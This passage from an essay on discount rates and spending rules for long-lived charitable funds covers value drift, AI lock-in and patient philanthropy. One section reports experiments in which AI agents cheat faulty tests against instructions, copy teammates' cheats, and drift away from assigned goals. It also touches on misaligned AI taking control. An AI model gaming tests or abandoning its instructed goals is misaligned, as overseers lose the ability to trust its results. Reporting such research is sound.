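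Value compromise is even harder to find in these prices. A bond pays the same amount whatever its holder plans to do with the money. If a charity's trustees start spending its money on themselves, the founder's purpose is entirely lost, but the charity's bonds are worth as much as before. The fear of value drift could affect interest rates only if many savers responded by spending sooner. Most people save for their own retirement or their children, so there may be too few such savers for the effect to show.

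### Whether any of this supports a near-zero rate

Some of these sources conflict less than they appear to. A median forecast of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within a century adds about 0.05 percentage points to a yearly discount rate. That would be too little to detect in a bond yield of 2%, so investors and AI researchers could hold the same beliefs. The British rate of 1.5% for health is also compatible with the view that benefits should not count for less merely because they come later, since most of that rate was an allowance for risk.

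Economists who answered zero for pure time preference and officials who use 0.5% disagree about how much later people matter, and no market price can settle that. If a founder uses zero, as 38% of the economists did, and adds the tournament experts' extinction risk, the total discount rate is between 0.08% and 0.18% a year. Adding 0.5% for institutional failure, the lowest rate that seemed reasonable, raises the total to at least 0.58%, which gives a benefit in 200 years a weight of at most about 0.31.

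Asking about more than one date could help show whether that last risk is growing. Suppose trustees were asked for the chance that their fund will still serve its purpose in 2050 and in 2100, and answered 90% and 50%. The implied hazard would be about 0.4% a year until 2050 and 1.2% a year from then until 2100. The 2022 tournament asked about extinction by both dates, but none of these surveys asked whether a fund would keep its purpose.

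## Whether AI could stop values from changing

AI may raise the risk of value compromise for several decades by speeding up change, and then let people end that risk. A founder who expects both would use a high discount rate for part of this century and a near-zero rate after that. This possibility is the best argument for giving the far future substantial weight despite a serious risk to values, but it depends on whether lock-in is possible and whose values it would preserve.

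### How an institution could keep its aims

The most detailed case that lock-in is possible is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research organisation Forethought. They assume that people have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. An institution could then store its aims exactly and carry them out faithfully. With the backing of most of the world's economic and military powers, it could defend itself for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They argue only that this would be feasible, not that it is likely.

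A written charter leaves many questions open. For example, nobody can ask Franklin whether loans to medical students fit his purpose. With AGI, an institution could store a whole mind instead of a document, and later managers could start it up and ask it such questions. The mind might be a digital emulation of the founder's brain, or an AI system that had discussed hundreds of borderline cases with the founder.

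Digital error correction would keep that copy exact. The simplest method is to store everything several times and trust the majority. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong after a century, and the errors are independent. The majority of three copies is then wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. Errors don't build up if the institution regularly compares the copies and repairs the faulty ones. Keeping the copies on different continents prevents one earthquake from destroying them all.

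AI systems don't age, so an institution run by them would not have to hand over to a new generation. It is unclear how much this would help preserve the institution's values. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators didn't age. Rebellions and invasions end many regimes before the ruler dies of old age. A regime whose soldiers and police were loyal AI systems would have little to fear from a rebellion, and a world government would have no foreign enemies.

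Exact storage doesn't rule out value drift. AI systems have to learn about the world to do their work, and learning could change what they want even if the computer never makes an error. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For important decisions, the institution starts up a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no chance to drift.
- It gives several copies the facts in different orders and checks whether they agree.
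- Systems that have learned little supervise those that have learned a lot, and the institution often resets systems to a tested state.

If some argument still made the copies disagree, a cautious institution could keep its systems away from that argument, or even stop all progress in philosophy.

None of this works unless people solve the alignment problem, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would face a relatively easy version of it, because it could run slow, expensive checks without worrying about competitors. If nobody solves the problem, they expect misaligned AI systems to end up in control.

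A single fund could use many of the same precautions without a world government, but they would protect only its values, not its money. If AI trustees ended value drift completely but the fund still faced a 0.1% yearly risk of expropriation, it would have an 82% chance of lasting 200 years and a 37% chance of lasting 1,000. To do better, it would need a world in which nobody could take its assets.

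### Why past change may not continue

In a later essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill says why he thinks values could stop changing. He is answering the objection that values have always changed, so they probably always will. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. In his view, people have failed to control the future because they die, they can't choose their successors' values exactly, and inventions and rivals upset their plans. He thinks technology may remove these obstacles.

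MacAskill adds to the mechanisms in the earlier report. People might modify their own minds so that no evidence could shake a religious or political belief. They might also design their successors, most of which would probably be AI systems, and choose what those successors want. A dictator who did this would not need to spy on the population, since the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. Even without a dictator, power could stop changing hands if groups settled other star systems that were much easier to defend than to attack.

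A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to become secure for the next 20, and then for the next 40, so it would not need a perfect method of staying in power at the start. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it leads to permanent control depends on how the risk changes from one stage to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first stage, 5% in the second, 2.5% in the third and so on, it has an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the chance stays at 10% in every stage, the risks add up without limit and the government eventually falls, although it would still have a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or more than 10,000 years.

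MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. This would fit, for example, a one in three chance that everything important is settled by 2100 and a two in three chance that nothing is. The estimate does not indicate whether the outcome will be good.

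### What lock-in does to the discount rate

Suppose the founder's values face a 1% risk of compromise each year for 50 years, after which lock-in ends the risk. The values then have a 61% chance of reaching lock-in intact, and every later benefit gets a weight of 0.61, whether it comes in 100 years or 100,000.

The table compares this case with two others. In one, the hazard never ends. In the other, lock-in has a one in three chance of happening in year 50 and otherwise never happens.

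| Year | Weight without lock-in | Weight with certain lock-in | Weight with a one in three chance of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.61 | 0.20 |

Lock-in can matter even if it is unlikely. With a one in three chance of lock-in, the weight on future benefits levels off at about 0.20, and the discount rate for one more year falls below 0.1% around year 340. Even a 1% chance would give a benefit in year 1,000 more than a hundred times the weight it has without lock-in.

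If the date is unknown, the founder's values are in a race. Let λ be the yearly chance of lock-in and h the yearly chance of a permanent loss before it. If both are constant, the chance that lock-in comes first is

λ/(λ + h)

The far future has a weight of one half when both rates are 1%, and 9% when λ is 0.1% instead. If faster technological change multiplies both rates by the same amount, the weight stays the same. A founder who worries about rapid change therefore needs to know whether it speeds up the loss of values more than it speeds up lock-in.

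These figures are based on the assumption that lock-in is equally likely whether or not the founder's values have survived, which may be too optimistic. MacAskill points out that people who seek absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. People who value open debate may also be reluctant to make anything permanent. If the chance of lock-in is only 20% when the founder's values are intact, the long-run weight in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.12, however likely lock-in is if those values have been lost.

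### Locking in the wrong values

Lock-in brings the risk and the discount rate to zero even if the values it fixes are bad. In the example where lock-in is certain, the founder's values are permanently lost in 39% of possible futures. The weight is 0.61 if those futures are worth nothing, 0.41 if they are half as bad as the intended future is good, and below zero if they are more than about 1.5 times as bad.

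Lock-in also prevents a society from recovering if its values are wrong. Suppose a society with the right values loses them at a rate of 1% a year, and one with the wrong values recovers at 3% a year. If today's values are right, the chance of locking in the right ones is 100% now and 78% after waiting 50 years. If today's values are wrong, the chance is zero now and 65% after 50 years. A founder who thinks both cases are equally likely should wait, because waiting raises the overall chance from 50% to 72%.

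Finnveden and colleagues see some appeal in partial lock-in. An institution could protect democratic voting or moral reflection and leave everything else open to change through them. This would suit a founder who wants later trustees to learn, but someone would still have to decide what counts as reflection rather than manipulation.

### Barnett's doubts and the pressure of competition

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this may be the most important century in history. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* later provided such a report.

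Matthew Barnett still finds lock-in highly speculative, so he prefers to tie the discount rate to the amount of change. He objects to treating the world in a billion years as no harder to predict than the world in a thousand, which is a good objection to a hazard of exactly zero. If lock-in leaves a hazard of one in a million a year, the values have a 99.9% chance of lasting another 1,000 years but practically no chance of lasting a billion. For a founder, though, that hazard means a discount rate of only 0.0001% a year, far below the 0.1% that counts as near zero.

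A deeper objection is that variation and selection never stop. Even if the first generation of advanced AI systems shares people's values, each generation will build the next, and small differences will appear along the way. The systems that are best at gaining resources will spread. Aligning the first generation would then only delay the loss of those values, and the regime needed to prevent all such evolution might be worse than the drift.

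The usual reply is that a capable AI system can compete just as hard whatever its ultimate goals. One whose goal is to cure the sick can spend a century gathering resources and then cure people, so competition would not favour greed over kindness. Finnveden and colleagues also argue that values matter little to the outcome once one coalition is dominant, because no invention is likely to let a tiny rival overtake it.

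But this reply assumes that checking a successor's values takes no time or resources. Systems that don't need their successors to share their values can copy themselves and try new designs more freely. Colonies often broke away from the countries that founded them, yet founding them still gave some of those countries enormous influence. Today's most powerful societies also aren't the ones that have tried hardest to keep everyone's opinions the same.

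How much this matters depends on how long competition lasts. Suppose careful and careless AI systems start with equal resources, and the careful ones grow by 29% a year instead of 30% because they spend more on checks. After 500 years, the careful systems would hold only 2% of the total. After 79 years, long enough for thirty doublings at 30% growth, they would still hold 35%. If physical limits ended growth at that point, and nobody could seize anyone else's resources, they would keep that share.

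Competition would therefore have to last a long time, or strongly favour carelessness, to remove a founder's values completely. Competition can also leave some early differences in place. Animals still carry genes and habits from hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition ever since. A founder who would be satisfied with a general concern for the sick therefore has a better chance than one who wants every detail of a charter preserved.

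### Whether today's AI agents keep their goals

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, keep their assigned goals. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. They instructed each model either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news articles and emails to push it towards the other goal. An agent's drift score is how far the share of its budget spent in line with its goal falls under pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

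When the instructions simply stated the goal, the agents scored 0.25 to 0.37 for cutting emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 for making money. Telling them to pursue that goal and ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift. In a harder test, the agents had to follow a different goal temporarily and then return to the original. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In 240 runs it never drifted in what it bought, though it sometimes failed to sell stocks it no longer needed.

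The content of the text seems to have mattered more than its length. When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. The agents seem to have drifted mainly because they repeated the pattern of their earlier actions, but the evidence for this is only suggestive.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, which showed almost no drift under pressure over 30 steps. But several strayed from the goal when they took over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini that had already drifted. In the hardest version, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. Most of the others recognised the goal and invested new money correctly, but kept the old, unsuitable stocks. An AI trustee that inherits a badly run fund might likewise know what the charter requires and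 still leave its predecessor's decisions in place.

AI agents may also drift towards values they learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs for each condition. When GPT-5 mini was told to put efficiency above security, and the code contained comments calling for the opposite, it went from always obeying its instructions to always disobeying them by the ninth task. It drifted very little when told to put security first. A founder who wants AI trustees to keep an unusual aim may therefore need to train them to hold it, since written instructions might not override the values they already have.

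Other results are more reassuring. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build computer games from scratch, which typically took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours. The agents rarely lost track of the goal. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models repeatedly rewrite their own standing instructions. Honesty, clarity and curiosity remained among the stated values throughout, even in a run with about 100 revisions. However, the study measured only the wording of the instructions, and a charity can keep its mission statement even after people with other aims have taken it over.

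### When one agent's cheating spreads

Several of the precautions in *AGI and Lock-in* rely on AI systems checking one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test what happens when agents see each other's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat.

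Even though an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and results varied widely between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

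Majority voting works only if the voters make their mistakes independently. If five agents each cheat 7% of the time and can't see each other's work, a majority of them will cheat about 0.3% of the time. If the other four can see the first agent's work and, when its cheat is accepted, each copy it 94% of the time, a majority will cheat about 7% of the time. An institution that relied on votes would have to stop the voters from seeing each other's work.

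Vaid also found some support for resetting systems. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Checking agents one at a time can miss a change in the whole group. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) simulated conversations between simulated people whose values came from an international survey. Few of them changed their views much as they talked, but the group ended up more concerned with survival than the survey respondents had been.

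### From hours to centuries

These experiments last hours at most, and the models do not learn permanently from them. Finnveden and colleagues worry about drift from years of learning, which none of the tests includes. The tests also mostly use goals written into the instructions, whereas a lasting institution would probably build its aims into the systems themselves. Many of the models are already out of date, so their results show neither that later systems will fail nor that a system could keep its goals for 200 years.

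Even a perfect record in such tests would prove little about such a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.2% per run. Suppose an AI trustee performs one comparable task a day for 200 years, or about 73,000 tasks, and any failure permanently corrupts it. It would need a failure rate below about one in 105,000 to have an even chance of staying loyal throughout. Researchers would have to observe more than 300,000 runs without failure to be reasonably confident of such a low rate. Even then, the result would apply only if the tasks of the 2220s resembled those in the test.

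## What the rate implies for a long-term fund

A founder who has estimated the risk to a fund's values still has to decide how much to spend this year. In 2020 Michael Dickens, who writes about charitable giving, worked through this decision using the model Ramsey built for a nation's savings.

### Spending at the discount rate

In Dickens's version, a fund earns a return r each year and makes grants with diminishing returns, which η measures as before. The founder wants to do as much good as possible over all time, weighting each year's good by a factor that falls at the rate δ. Dickens doesn't discount later people for being later, so δ consists of risks. The best plan is to spend the same share of the fund every year:

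[r(η − 1) + δ]/η

With logarithmic utility, where η is 1, this share is δ. A fund with a total hazard of 0.5% a year should spend 0.5% of its money every year. If it earns 5%, both the fund and its grants will grow by about 4.5% a year. The return doesn't affect the share, because a higher return has two effects that cancel out. It makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes the fund richer later, so an extra pound will do less good then.

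For other values of η, the share depends heavily on the return. With the same 5% return and 0.5% hazard, it is 2% if η is 1.5 and zero if η is 0.9. If η is 0.9 or lower, there is no best plan, because the founder always gains by waiting another year but does no good by waiting forever.

Dickens estimates the parts of δ separately:

| Reason for discounting | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | 0.001–0.2% |
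| AI that makes money useless, through extinction or extreme abundance | 0.001–3% |
| Expropriation | 0–0.05% |
| Value drift in institutions | 0.5% |
| Changes in opportunities for giving | −10% to 10% |

Without the last row, Dickens puts the total at 0.5% to 2.3%. The upper ends in the table add up to about 3.75%, but some rows overlap. Extinction caused by AI appears in two of them, and Trammell's 0.5% for value drift already includes expropriation. Value drift makes up nearly all of the total at the low end. Dickens's best guess is 0.5% to 1% for a fund that fights global poverty, and perhaps 0.5% in the long run because of value drift.

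Dickens uses the familiar estimate that individual donors have a roughly 10% risk of losing their values each year. At that rate, someone who plans to invest privately and give in 20 years has a 12% chance of doing so. An institution with a 0.5% annual risk has a 90% chance of still serving its purpose after the same period.

The last row could outweigh all the others. The best charities may become unable to use more money well, or donors may learn to find better charities. Dickens concedes that such changes affect what money can achieve, not how much later wellbeing matters, and includes them in δ only to simplify the mathematics. For little-studied causes, Dickens expects learning to make the total negative, which would mean postponing most spending until the learning slows.

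Dickens also suggests that improving the estimate of δ might do more good than any other use of charitable money. A commenter objected that this result depends on the model's starting wealth of one unit. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives a formula for the cost of using the wrong rate that holds for a fund of any size. With logarithmic utility, planning for a rate of 0.8% when the true rate is 0.5% is as bad as losing 12% of the fund. That would justify a good deal of research for a large fund, but it is not enough to make the research the best use of charitable money.

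### When the hazard changes

Dickens shows that spending should fall as the discount rate falls, but leaves open how much today's rate matters compared with the long-run rate. This question has an exact answer if utility is logarithmic.

Suppose the founder divides the money today into one pot for each future year. A 1% larger pot does the same amount of extra good whatever its size, provided the fund still serves its purpose when the year comes. An extra pound in the pot for year t is therefore worth S(t) divided by the size of that pot. If this value differed between two years, the founder could gain by moving a pound from one pot to the other, so in the best plan every pot is proportional to S(t). For the present year S is 1, which makes the share to spend now

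1 / ∫ S(t) dt

The integral is the expected number of years before the loss. With a constant hazard h it equals 1/h, which gives Dickens's rule again.

If the hazard is 2% a year for 50 years and 0.1% a year after that, the expected time before the loss is about 400 years. The fund should therefore spend 0.25% of its assets a year now, an eighth of the rate based on today's hazard alone, and 0.1% a year after the first 50 years.

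A rising hazard has the opposite effect. The earlier example, in which a hazard of 0.1% grows by 2% a year, gives these shares for a fund that is still intact:

| Year | Hazard in that year | Expected years left | Share to spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 130 | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.27% | 89 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 0.74% | 55 | 1.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 30 | 3.4% |
| 200 | 5.5% | 14 | 7.1% |

The share of the fund spent in the first year is nearly eight times that year's hazard, because the founder has to allow for the higher risk in later years. With a 5% return, the fund should keep growing until about year 178 and then shrink. A founder who ignored the trend and spent 0.1% of the fund every year would do no better than one who started with a sixth of the money and followed the rule. Even a founder who raised the share spent each year to match that year's hazard would lose the equivalent of 42% of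 the money.

If the hazard is equally likely to stay at 0.1% a year or to grow, the expected time left is the average of 1,000 and 130 years, or 565 years, and the share to spend each year drops to 0.18%. A 50% chance that the hazard stays constant therefore removes most of the case for faster spending. With the rates that seemed more realistic for institutions, where the hazard starts at 0.5% and grows by 0.6% a year, the fund has an expected 112 years left and should spend 0.9% a year.

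### A ten-year test

The charity Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, studied the choice between spending and investing before setting up a fund of its own. Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020) imagines a donor called Mary who has $1 million and wants to do the most good over the long term. She can give now, or invest in a stock index fund and give in ten years. The study multiplies three factors to compare the two:

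- how much the investment grows
- the extent to which the money still goes to high-impact causes, which the study calls persistence
- how much more or less good a dollar does in ten years than today.

The result is a 70% chance that investing does more good than giving now. On average, investing does nine times as much good, with a 90% range from 0.1 to almost 40 times. If the ratio follows a lognormal distribution with that range, its median is only about 2, so the average depends heavily on a small chance of very large gains.

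Those gains come mostly from learning. Founders Pledge surveyed experts, many of whom saw a meaningful chance that ten years of learning would make giving more than ten times as cost-effective. They thought the field was so new that much remained to discover. For helping people alive today, where researchers already knew more, the average advantage of investing was 2.1 and the chance that investing did better was only 50%. For reducing animal suffering, the figures were 4.2 and 60%.

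Readers asked why donors shouldn't pay for the learning directly. Founders Pledge separates learning that happens whatever Mary does from learning that her own grants bring about. The second kind is a reason to give now. The main comparison also leaves out grants that attract more money or people to a cause later. Such grants might grow as fast as an investment and benefit from the same learning.

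Persistence affected the result less than either of the other factors, largely because the horizon was only ten years. A fund with a hazard of 0.5% a year has a 95% chance of keeping its purpose for ten years, but only a 37% chance of keeping it for 200. The study therefore provides little evidence about a fund that might wait for centuries, which is the kind Founders Pledge was considering.

The fund opened in late 2021. Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that it started with $1 million as a trust within the organisation's British charity. According to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*, it now has about $3.25 million invested and is due to become independent after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. It holds most of its money back for an extraordinary need or opportunity, but makes one small grant a year to stay in practice. The three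 grants so far were $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The last went to METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

The 2025 grant is about 0.17% of the fund's present size. Under the logarithmic rule, that share would suit a fund with about 600 expected years left, far longer than the historical records support. But the rule is for a founder who pays for an entire cause alone, and this fund is a tiny part of what donors spend on the future.

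### Waiting while others spend

Other donors change the decision because they can pay for the early years. Trammell models two funders who support the same cause and differ only in patience. In the simplest equilibrium, the patient funder spends nothing until a switch date, by which time the impatient one has spent everything. With logarithmic utility, the switch comes in year

t* = (1/δH) × ln[1 + (BH δH)/(BL δL) × exp(δL/δH − 1)]

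where BH and δH are the impatient funder's budget and discount rate, and BL and δL are the patient funder's. If the budgets are equal and the rates are 2% and 0.5%, the patient funder waits about 53 years. If the impatient funder has ten times as much money, the wait is about 150 years.

The patient funder waits because the early years already receive more than it thinks they should. The impatient funder knows this, so it spends faster and leaves the later years to the patient one. If both had to commit to a schedule at the same time, the switch in the first example would come after 80 years instead of 53. Trammell also finds equilibria that are better for both funders, in which they keep to a joint schedule because each would punish the other for breaking it.

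These results assume constant discount rates. A more general version allows the rates to change, as long as the patient funder's stays below the impatient funder's at every date. A danger that threatens both equally, such as extinction, raises both rates without changing which is lower. Value drift in a fund that waits for centuries raises only that fund's rate, which would pass 2% in about year 150 under the rising hazard.

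Suppose a large funder spends 2% of its money each year and ignores a very small patient fund. The large funder's grants then grow 2 percentage points more slowly than invested money, so with logarithmic utility a pound in the small fund becomes 2% more useful each year. The table gives the expected good from waiting, after accounting for the hazard, as a multiple of the good from spending today.

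| Years of waiting | Constant hazard of 0.5% | Hazard of 0.1% growing by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 150 | 9.5 | 7.7 |
| 200 | 20 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 43 | 0.09 |

If the hazard is constant, the small fund should wait until it is large enough to affect the total, but if the hazard rises, the fund should spend by about year 150 even if it is still small. A fund that waited 250 years would do less than a tenth of the good it could do now.

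American law requires most charitable foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell calculates that for a patient funder with a tiny share of a cause's money, such a minimum can be almost as bad as losing everything. A rising hazard weakens that conclusion too. If waiting for the best possible time multiplies the good the fund does by only 7.7, having to spend everything immediately would reduce the fund's value by 87%, and a 5% minimum would reduce it by less.

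### The objections of December 2025

Economists and philanthropists call this strategy patient philanthropy. In *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, Bouchard (2025) first objects that poor people would rather have the money now. At a return of 7%, $10 billion grows to $8.68 trillion in a century. If that is a good investment, a donor could give poor people the $10 billion and let them invest it themselves. If they would rather spend it on food and medicine, that probably helps them more.

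Trammell replied that people care too little about their own later lives and about their descendants, so a donor who cares equally about every generation should be more patient than the recipients. Another commenter added that a donor can't give money directly to people who will be born in 80 years. Only part of any money given to their grandparents would reach them, because the grandparents would spend some of it first. This answers the objection only if the later generation would gain more from the money than the earlier ones. A third commenter doubted that the later generation would gain more, citing trials of cash transfers in which a durable metal roof saved a family at least 19% of the roof's cost every year.

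Bouchard's other main argument is that saving a life could become much more expensive. At $5,500 or less per life, $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million lives today. In a century, if the poorest countries have become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million. The $8.68 trillion would then save only about 1.2 million lives.

The outcome depends on whether the cost of saving a life grows faster than the investment. In this example, the cost grows by about 7.5% a year. If it reached only $750,000, waiting would save more than 11 million lives. But 7% is a high return after inflation, and the calculation includes no hazard. With a hazard of 0.5% a year, the expected number of lives saved by waiting falls from 1.2 million to about 700,000.

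*A simple case for patient philanthropy* uses historical averages and reaches the opposite conclusion. Real returns on shares have averaged about 5.2% a year over 125 years, while the income threshold for the world's poorest tenth has grown by 2.62% a year over the past 35 years. With logarithmic utility, a small cash gift therefore does about 2.5% more good for every year the donor waits. A hazard of 2.5% a year would cancel that advantage, and the disputed 2% rate for charities would remove most of it. Cash is also the simplest case because, as a reader pointed out, other donors may soon fully fund the best health programmes, and a donor who waits would miss the chance to fund them first.

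Bouchard also considers it nearly certain that governments would outlaw patient funds that tried to become as rich as compound interest implies. There is some precedent for this. Trammell cites a 1961 newspaper report on the American government's fight against trusts designed to grow for 500 years. The risk rises with the size of the fund, so investment success makes it worse. Trammell answered that the argument for patience already allows for a yearly risk of expropriation and doesn't require anyone to wait exactly 100 years. That is a fair reply if the risk is constant, but if it grows with the fund, the founder should start spending before the fund becomes a target.

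One commenter on the essay, Jason, thought that trustees could often foresee a threat and spend the money in time. Founders Pledge's first design for the fund similarly listed a sharp rise in the risk of expropriation as a reason to spend. This works for a hostile law that takes years to pass, but it offers no protection against value drift, because trustees whose values have drifted won't see any reason to spend quickly.

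### Ways to lower the hazard

A founder can also try to reduce the risk, and Dickens favours dividing the money among several bodies. Suppose five funds each face an independent hazard of 0.5% a year. After 200 years, the expected share of the money still serving its purpose is 37%, the same as for a single fund, but the chance that at least one fund survives is 90%. Dividing the money helps if returns diminish, because a nearly certain moderate loss then does less damage than a large chance of losing everything.

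If the money were spread over many such bodies, their failures would act like a slightly lower return instead of threatening the whole plan. If the only remaining danger were a 0.1% annual risk of extinction, the bodies together should spend 0.1% a year, whereas a single fund should spend 0.6%. Spreading the money doesn't protect against a change in the whole society's values, which would affect all of the bodies. Dickens adds that wealthy donors seldom divide their money this way, probably because they don't trust other people to keep their values or to choose grants well.

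A sunset date, by which the fund must spend everything, limits how long the risk can last. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What is more urgent than today* reports that more than a quarter of 524 foundations surveyed were considering a time limit. One of the main reasons was fear that later generations would not respect the donor's wishes. Atlantic Philanthropies' *“Deliberate Deployment” or Perpetuity* describes foundations that spend everything within a limited period, often 15 to 30 years. With a hazard of 0.5% a year, a 30-year fund has an 86% chance of keeping its purpose to the end, and the founder can choose most of the trustees personally.

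A fund that sets a closing date gives up its later years, which may be worth little if the hazard is rising. In the running example, a fund that closes in year 150 loses only about 11 of its 130 expected years. With a constant hazard of 0.1%, it would lose about 860 of 1,000.

Early spending on safeguards such as auditors protects every later year. In the running example, halving the hazard at every date extends the expected time until the fund's values are lost from 130 years to 161, while halving the hazard's growth rate extends it to about 201. A founder who fears that technology will keep raising the risk should therefore prefer safeguards that improve along with the technology, even if they do less at first. Successful safeguards would also justify slower spending on grants, lowering the share to spend from 0.8% to 0.6% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

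A binding charter is the most direct protection against drift, but it also limits what trustees can learn. In its first design, Founders Pledge (2020) proposed a legally fixed aim of providing "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", whenever they live, but left investment out of the aim so trustees could change strategy. It also suggested making the fund a separate legal entity, so that it would not depend on Founders Pledge, and having a careful process for choosing successors to the first trustees.

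Such a broad aim leaves room for new moral insights, but it would be hard to enforce because trustees with very different values could all claim to be providing the maximum benefit. A court could enforce a narrow rule like Franklin's much more easily, but such a rule can become useless as the world changes.

Suppose a strict charter halves a 1% annual hazard of value drift but prevents all learning. The values are then 2.7 times as likely to survive for 200 years as they would be under a flexible charter. Trustees with a flexible charter would do as much good in expectation if they learned to achieve 2.7 times as much with each pound, which takes an improvement of only 0.5% a year. In the first decade, the strict charter adds 5% to the expected good, while the experts in the Founders Pledge survey thought that learning might multiply it by more than ten.

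Flexibility is most valuable at the beginning, when there is most to learn. Dickens argues that learning must eventually slow down, since nobody can improve on the best possible use of the money, whereas the risk of drift may continue or grow. That would favour a charter that becomes stricter over time. But later trustees would be the ones tightening it, and if their values had already drifted, they would make the drift permanent.
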